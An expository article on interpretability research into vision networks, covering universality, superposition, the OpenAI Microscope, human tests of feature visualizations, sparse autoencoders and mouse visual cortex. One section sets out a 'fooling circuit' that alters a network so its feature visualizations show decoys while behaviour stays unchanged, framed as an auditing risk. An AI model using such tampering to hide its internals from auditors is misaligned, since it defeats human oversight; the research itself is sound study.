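Universality determines how much of this work carries over to the next model. Olah and colleagues wrote that if it holds in a strong form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few models that matter to society and hope these stop changing every year.

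The team had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and had seen some low-level features recur in models trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They did not regard this as proof, because two neurons in different networks can respond to many of the same photographs without detecting the same thing, as a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies would. A proper test would establish what the neurons in each network detect and then show that similar weights connect them.

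*High-Low Frequency Detectors* partly meets that demand. In AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a residual network, the detectors again combine a fine-texture component with a coarse-texture one. They appear 29% to 33% of the way through the networks whose depths the article compares. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) later described a curve detector built from line detectors in a vision transformer, a very different kind of network.

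All this evidence concerns simple features in early layers, which almost any collection of photographs might produce. It does little to show whether networks share the more abstract features that a microscope would be used to study. As a counterexample, Olah mentioned in the 2020 talk that some models trained to play Atari games seemed largely not to learn meaningful features.

### Dog heads facing left and right

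ImageNet includes about a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 uses many neurons to recognize them. One circuit has two mirrored pathways that span three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. The weights also reflect where the parts belong, so a neuron for a head with a neck responds to the head only on the correct side.

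This surprised Olah and colleagues, since gradient descent could have produced something cruder, such as a neuron that responds to any jumble of eyes, snout and fur. They acknowledged that more direct connections bypass the two pathways. In the talk, Olah reported that when the team removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. An image of what the neuron detects could not have shown that the network depends on it this way.

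### Neurons with several meanings

Neuron 55 in the layer mixed4e, or 4e:55 for short, is the cat and car neuron that the diversity term had revealed. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization produces whiskers, eyes, furry legs and shiny bodywork, so the neuron does not seem to detect a subtle property that cats and cars share.

Olah and colleagues described such polysemantic neurons as a major challenge for their programme, because the weights between them are ambiguous. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them covers 25 possible connections between meanings. For example, a positive weight out of 4e:55 does not show whether the connection matters for cats, cars or both.

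The car circuit suggests why networks mix unrelated features in the same neuron. A neuron in layer mixed4c of InceptionV1 detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its image patch with windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping it in another pure car detector. It had already separated cars from dogs by then, so it doesn't mix them because it can't tell them apart. The team named this superposition and proposed that it saves neurons for more important tasks.

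Suppose, as an invented example, that three neurons detect poodles, beagles and huskies. A beagle produces the activations 0, 1, 0, and a car produces ½, ½, ½. Two neurons in a later layer can recover the car and the beagle:

car = max(0, poodle + beagle + husky − 1)

beagle = max(0, beagle − poodle − husky)

A car alone gives ½ for the car and 0 for the beagle, while a beagle alone gives 0 for the car and 1 for the beagle. Three neurons therefore carry four features. The scheme becomes unreliable when a beagle and a car appear together. The activations are then ½, 1½ and ½, which give 1½ for the car and ½ for the beagle. Olah and colleagues noted that the dog feature can still be recovered as long as dogs and cars do not appear together.

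Large layers have much more room for this. A layer with n neurons has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Features in almost perpendicular directions interfere with each other only slightly.

Superposition is a serious problem for studying a network neuron by neuron. In the talk, Olah raised the possibility that a feature that is only ever a small part of many neurons might never appear in an image of any one of them. At that time the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) attributes the limited success of the original circuit analysis in later layers, which hold the features closest to objects and categories, to polysemantic neurons. Olah and colleagues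 hoped either to "unfold" a network into one with pure features or to train networks without polysemantic neurons. Researchers later pursued the first idea using sparse autoencoders.

### The OpenAI Microscope

Anyone who wanted to check claims about particular neurons first had to generate images of them. This was tedious for one neuron and could take hundreds of hours of computing on graphics processors for whole networks. In April 2020, OpenAI put a collection of these images online. Its *Microscope* announcement describes images for every significant layer and neuron of several vision models, but lists the number of models as eight in one place and nine in another. OpenAI compared the models to the few species that biologists study in depth.

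A visitor chose a model, a layer and a neuron, and then a technique, such as feature visualization or dataset examples. The images appeared within seconds, whereas generating them had taken minutes, and OpenAI credited this speed with helping the team discover the high-low frequency detectors. Each neuron also had its own link, which removed a common source of confusion among the five versions of InceptionV1 in circulation.

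OpenAI's example of a claim that others could now examine was that neuron 4c:447 is a car detector built from a wheel detector, 4b:373, and a window detector, 4b:237. A reader could open the three neurons' pages and judge whether the images showed cars, wheels and windows. Checking whether the first neuron is built from the other two requires the weights, which the site did not yet display when *Curve Detectors* appeared later in 2020. Readers had to get them from the models, which were already open source.

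## Later tests of the images, the features and the circuits, 2021 to 2026

The OpenAI Microscope let anyone look at a neuron's images and judge what the neuron detects, but it did not show how often such judgments are right. Researchers outside OpenAI began to measure this, and others later re-examined the claims about features and circuits with better tools.

### How well the images inform people

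Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed volunteers nine images that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activate it least. The volunteers then had to pick which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, strongly activates the channel. With images made by the 2017 method, ten volunteers chose correctly 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With photographs, which the researchers had meant only as a baseline, they chose correctly 92% of the time, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average.

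In a second experiment with 23 people, participants already familiar with such networks did no better than novices. When participants saw only one reference image, they answered correctly 65% of the time if it was an optimized image and 73% of the time if it was a photograph.

The optimized images clearly carry information, but the task favours photographs because someone can match two similar pictures without knowing which part of them the neuron responds to. The experiment therefore did not test the main argument for optimization, which is that it isolates what causes a neuron to respond.

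Comments from reviewers and audiences led the group to a second design. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a plain square covering part of it. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation, which should be easy for anyone who knows what causes the activation.

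The 323 people recruited online found the task hard. They chose correctly in about 67% of trials with optimized images, 66% to 67% with photographs or other reference images, and 60% with no reference images. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible would have scored 63%. The two first authors, who had designed the task, did only slightly better than the recruits.

The experiment therefore provides no evidence that optimized images are better at revealing causes. However, it was limited by its use of a fixed-size square, which cannot isolate a small feature, and by its choice of channels. The researchers drew these from only two of the parallel branches in each Inception block, leaving out the branch that holds most of the curve detectors, the best-understood neurons in the network.

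### Larger models are no easier to read

Olah had predicted that a model's concepts would become crisper as the model approached human ability. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the photograph-picking task with nine models, from InceptionV1, the smallest, to one with 89 million parameters. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million, and their ImageNet accuracy ranged from roughly 60% to 85%. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

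With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every model. No newer model was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs did slightly worse. With optimized images, scores tended to fall as the models became more accurate. Part of that fall may come from the method of making the images, which its inventors had tuned for InceptionV1. The researchers did, however, adjust the most important settings for each model.

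Even these scores came from an easy test, because the two photographs were taken from the extremes of a unit's responses. For two models, the researchers made the task slightly harder by choosing the stronger photograph from around the 99th percentile instead of the very top. Scores with photographs dropped sharply, and scores with optimized images fell almost to chance. People who recognize what activates a unit most may still be unable to predict its ordinary behaviour. Cammarata had a similar difficulty with the weak responses of curve neuron 379.

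The results for single neurons count against Olah's forecast, but they do not settle it for concepts in general, because a larger model could have crisper concepts spread over many neurons. Zimmermann and colleagues tested one unit at a time, so they could not have detected such concepts.

### Making the images show something else

Someone can also alter a network so that a clear image is wrong about what a unit detects. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues modified InceptionV1 so that one unit's feature visualization showed the Mona Lisa, while the network still classified photographs almost as before.

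Their "fooling circuit" exploits the fact that images look unlike photographs while a program is optimizing them. The researchers built a small classifier into the network that told the two apart with 99.49% accuracy. In simplified form, the altered unit computes

A = max(0, F − k·e) + max(0, D − k·(1 − e))

Here F is the original unit's activation, D is the decoy's, and k is a very large number. The classifier outputs e = 0 for a photograph and e = 1 for an image under optimization. With F = 3, D = 5 and k = 100, a photograph gives 3 + 0 = 3, the same as the original unit. An image under optimization gives 0 + 5 = 5, so the search moves towards whatever the decoy detects. When the researchers used the circuit to shuffle the images of all the units in the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

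A second method, which needs no classifier, relies on the fact that optimized images activate units far more strongly than photographs do. The researchers added a term to each unit that stays at zero until the activation exceeds anything a photograph produces. Optimizing for any of the 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then produced nearly the same image, and the network's accuracy did not change.

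Both methods require someone to tamper with the network. Such tampering is a serious problem for auditing, where a developer may want to hide something, but it matters less for microscope AI, whose users could train the model themselves.

Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that photographs cause in the earlier layers of an unaltered InceptionV1 with those caused by images optimized for its classes. If the network processed a crocodile photograph and the optimized crocodile image in the same way, both should activate roughly the same neurons. In the first two thirds of the network, the activations for the optimized image were no more similar to those for crocodile photographs than the activations for photographs of flowers or pizza were. The similarity rose only in the last third. This is good evidence against treating a class image as a record of how the network recognizes the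 class. It is weaker evidence about curve detectors and other early neurons, because the comparison covered only images made for the last layer.

The researchers also found channels that never respond to any photograph in the training set but still produce ordinary-looking feature visualizations. A visualization therefore doesn't prove that the network uses the channel. These channels made up between 0.2% and 0.7% of the total in the ResNets they examined. InceptionV1 had none, so this problem does not affect the original findings.

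### What the theorem rules out

The same paper contains a mathematical result about a reader who knows only where a unit's activation is highest and lowest, and its values at those points. In an invented example, a unit has a single input x between 0 and 1, and its activation never decreases as x grows, going from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. The activation might stay near 0 until just before x = 1, or jump almost to 1 just after x = 0. The reader cannot tell which, so at x = 0.5 the activation could be close to 0 or to 1, and the safest guess is ½.

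Geirhos and colleagues proved that the same holds for neural networks in general, including trained ones. No method of interpreting the two extremes can guarantee a better prediction of a unit's activation for a new image than the midpoint, or even guarantee to identify which extreme the activation is closer to. Guarantees are possible only under very strong assumptions about the unit, such as that its activation changes very slowly as the image changes.

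The theorem rules out a guarantee for every possible network, but the networks that training produces may be much more predictable. Borowski's volunteers were right 82% of the time on a task close to the one in the theorem. The result also does not apply to someone with more evidence than the two extremes, such as the Circuits team, which had looked at weaker responses, drawn its own test curves and read the weights.

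Geirhos and colleagues wrote that they did not consider the method a "dead end". They suggested building networks whose units are simple enough to read reliably. They found very preliminary support for this idea in InceptionV1, where people understood a unit somewhat better if the first steps of its optimization ran in a nearly straight line.

### Keeping the images close to photographs

Another remedy is to stop optimized images from drifting so far from real ones. The methods of Fel and colleagues and of Görgün and colleagues do this by matching statistics of photographs. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from a different goal. Instead of the single image that activates a feature most, they want a sample of images that activate it strongly on average and otherwise differ as little as possible from the natural range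 of images. They show that the best solution gives each image x the probability

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where p(x) is how common the image is naturally, s(x) is the feature's activation and β sets how strongly activation counts.

In an invented example, three kinds of image have natural frequencies of 90%, 9% and 1% and produce activations of 0, 1 and 2. If β is set so that each extra unit of activation multiplies an image's weight by ten, the weights are 0.9, 0.9 and 1, and the three kinds make up 32%, 32% and 36% of the sample. Ordinary feature visualization would show only the third kind. The sample also includes weaker responses, which are the ones people had failed to predict.

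Zhou and colleagues draw such samples with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a realistic picture in many small steps. At each step, their program also nudges the picture towards a higher activation. They tested this on 100 features of the vision model DINOv3. Four people and two AI models rated how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The people gave the new method 2.92 on average, against 1.92 for Fel and colleagues' method.

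Realistic images should also prevent the fooling circuit from working, since it depends on a classifier that can tell optimized images from photographs. But the generator is a learned prior, which *Feature Visualization* had deliberately avoided. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour natural-looking explanations and hide unnatural patterns that the model responds to. Their raters judged clarity and did not predict activations. The rating study also left out dataset examples, so it cannot show whether the new images would do better than the photographs that did best in Borowski's experiment.

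### Features that no single neuron shows

If a network spreads its features over many neurons, better pictures of single neurons can achieve only so much. A sparse autoencoder looks for the features instead. It approximates a layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each d is the direction of one feature, each f is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalizes the total activity of the features.

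The invented dog and car neurons from the account of superposition show why the penalty helps. A car activates the poodle, beagle and husky neurons at ½ each. The autoencoder could encode this as half a poodle, half a beagle and half a husky, with a total activity of 1½. With a separate car feature in the direction (½, ½, ½), it needs a total activity of only 1, so training favours the car feature.

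Gorton applied this method to the first five layers of InceptionV1, including mixed3b, which contains the ten curve detectors. Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to drawn curves in orientations that had no dedicated neuron, so a search through the network's neurons could not find these detectors.

Other features came from neurons that had been hard to explain. Neuron 44 in the second layer, which Olah's team could not classify, split into detectors for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and fine stripes. Neuron 359 in mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, split into a detector for each and a third feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected an error and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty on activity. In these, the third feature shrank and the two single-curve features grew.

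This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it means the list of features depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and gives examples but no systematic count. Its original version also assumed that each feature stays within one branch of an Inception block. Later experiments showed that many features spread across branches, so autoencoders trained on one branch still miss some. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* leaves a large-scale account of the network to future work and suggests automating it.

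### Curve circuits in a vision transformer

Sparse autoencoders also let researchers look for familiar features in vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other, whereas a neuron in an early layer of InceptionV1 receives input only from a small neighbourhood. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, researchers trained autoencoders on every layer of three such models and labelled 6,600 features by hand. In the second layer of one model, they found curve detectors that each respond to a particular angle and together cover all angles.

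They then traced what activates one detector for the upper half of a curve. Colour contrasts combine into lines, lines combine into a simpler curve detector, and lines and simple curves combine into the full detector. InceptionV1 builds its curves in much the same order. This comes closer to the test that Olah and colleagues had set for universality, since it compares how the features arise as well as what they respond to. But this is only one example, and the method estimates the connections from gradients and ignores the exchange of information between patches.

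The researchers also measured how much of a model's decision such circuits explain. They kept a small set of important features and replaced the rest with typical values. In one model, the selected features preserved 94% of the score for the correct class, averaged over circuits of different sizes, compared with 61% for selected neurons and 30% for random features. This is a step towards Goh's replacement standard but does not meet it, because the circuits can include an error term for whatever the autoencoder failed to capture.

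In one circuit, the model used graffiti as evidence for "freight car". When the researchers switched off such features for seven classes, the model became better at distinguishing the real object from a picture of the misleading cue alone, and its overall accuracy barely changed. Like the noodles in the wok, the finding is useful for correcting a model, but people learn nothing new about freight cars from it.

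The study is also relevant to Olah's forecast. In blind ratings, people found the autoencoder features much more interpretable than neurons, but features in the middle layers were less interpretable than those in the early and late ones. Some middle-layer features represented things like vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects, which raters had to work hard to recognize. A model can thus contain concepts that are hard for people to grasp even when its overall ability does not exceed that of humans.

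### High and low frequencies in the mouse brain

Evidence for universality also comes from animals. Textbooks describe two main types of neuron in the first stage of the visual cortex, according to Bernstein Network's *How mice see* (2026). Both specialize in edges between light and dark, but one type needs the edge in an exact position, while the other tolerates shifts. In *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, published in Nature Neuroscience in early 2026, Ding, Tran and colleagues found neurons that fit neither description.

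The researchers showed 5,100 ImageNet photographs to awake mice, for half a second each, and recorded thousands of neurons with a microscope that detects their activity as light. Overnight, they trained an artificial network, or "digital twin", to predict each neuron's response to any image. They then applied feature visualization to the twin to find the image with the highest predicted response for each neuron. Next, they created 20 more images per neuron that differed from one another as much as possible but kept the predicted response at 85% or more of that maximum.

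The next day, the team showed these images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons in eight animals, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, close to the predicted 85%. As a control, the team showed photographs that were more similar to the best image, pixel by pixel, than the varied images were. These produced only 63% of the response to the varied images.

For many neurons, the 20 images had one part that always showed the same pattern and another that showed different pieces of the same texture, which could shift freely. The team built new images with this structure, which activated the living neurons 86% as strongly as the originals did, compared with 31% for images made entirely of shifting texture.

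In about three quarters of the neurons, the shifting part also preferred finer patterns than the fixed part. Such a neuron could help an animal find the edge of an object whose texture differs from the background, even where the brightness is the same. When the researchers filled natural outlines with stripes, the digital twin predicted that 99% of the neurons would respond most to an image containing a boundary. The evidence for this role is less direct than for the two parts, because the researchers tested the striped images only on the digital twin and not on the mice.

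The resemblance to InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors is close. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues had written that it would be extremely strong evidence for universality if artificial networks predicted a feature that biologists then found, and they had mentioned these detectors as a candidate. Ding and colleagues did not set out to test that idea. They searched for whatever variations a neuron tolerates and, by their account, noticed the resemblance afterwards. In their discussion, they call it "striking" and cite the Distill article on the detectors.

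That makes the result weaker than the one hoped for in *Zoom In*, though a team that is not looking for a pattern is less likely to imagine it. The match is also incomplete. Tolerance for shifting texture on only one side is central to the mouse finding but not to the description of the artificial detectors. The team did not show that the mouse neurons combine separate inputs for fine and coarse texture, as InceptionV1 does.

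The study is also close to microscope AI in practice. Researchers trained a model to predict data, studied the model, learned something neuroscientists had not known, and confirmed the finding outside the model. The main difference is that they optimized images for the model's outputs, which were its predictions for each mouse neuron, and did not need to understand the layers in between.

### The move to language models

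While these tests were under way, much of the research on features and circuits moved from images to text. Olah co-wrote a 2021 framework for studying circuits in transformers and one of the 2023 studies that Gorton credits with extracting interpretable features from language models. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders, and circuits made of their features, largely on language models before applying them to vision models. Text has practical advantages for this work. Zhou and colleagues point out that it comes in discrete units, while the meanings in an image blend together, and a short sentence has far fewer parts to trace than an image with hundreds of patches. Language models are also closer than image models to the predictive models that Hubinger had described and to Olah's example of Google Translate.
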